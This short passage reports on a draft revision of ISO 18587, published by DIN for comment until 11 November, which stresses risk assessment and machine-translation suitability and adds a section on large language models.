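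The next edition of ISO 18587 may help teams make this choice. Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that the revision puts more emphasis on assessing risk and on deciding whether machine translation suits a text. The German standards body, DIN (2026), published the draft in September and took comments until 11 November. The draft includes a table of questions about suitability and a section on large language models.
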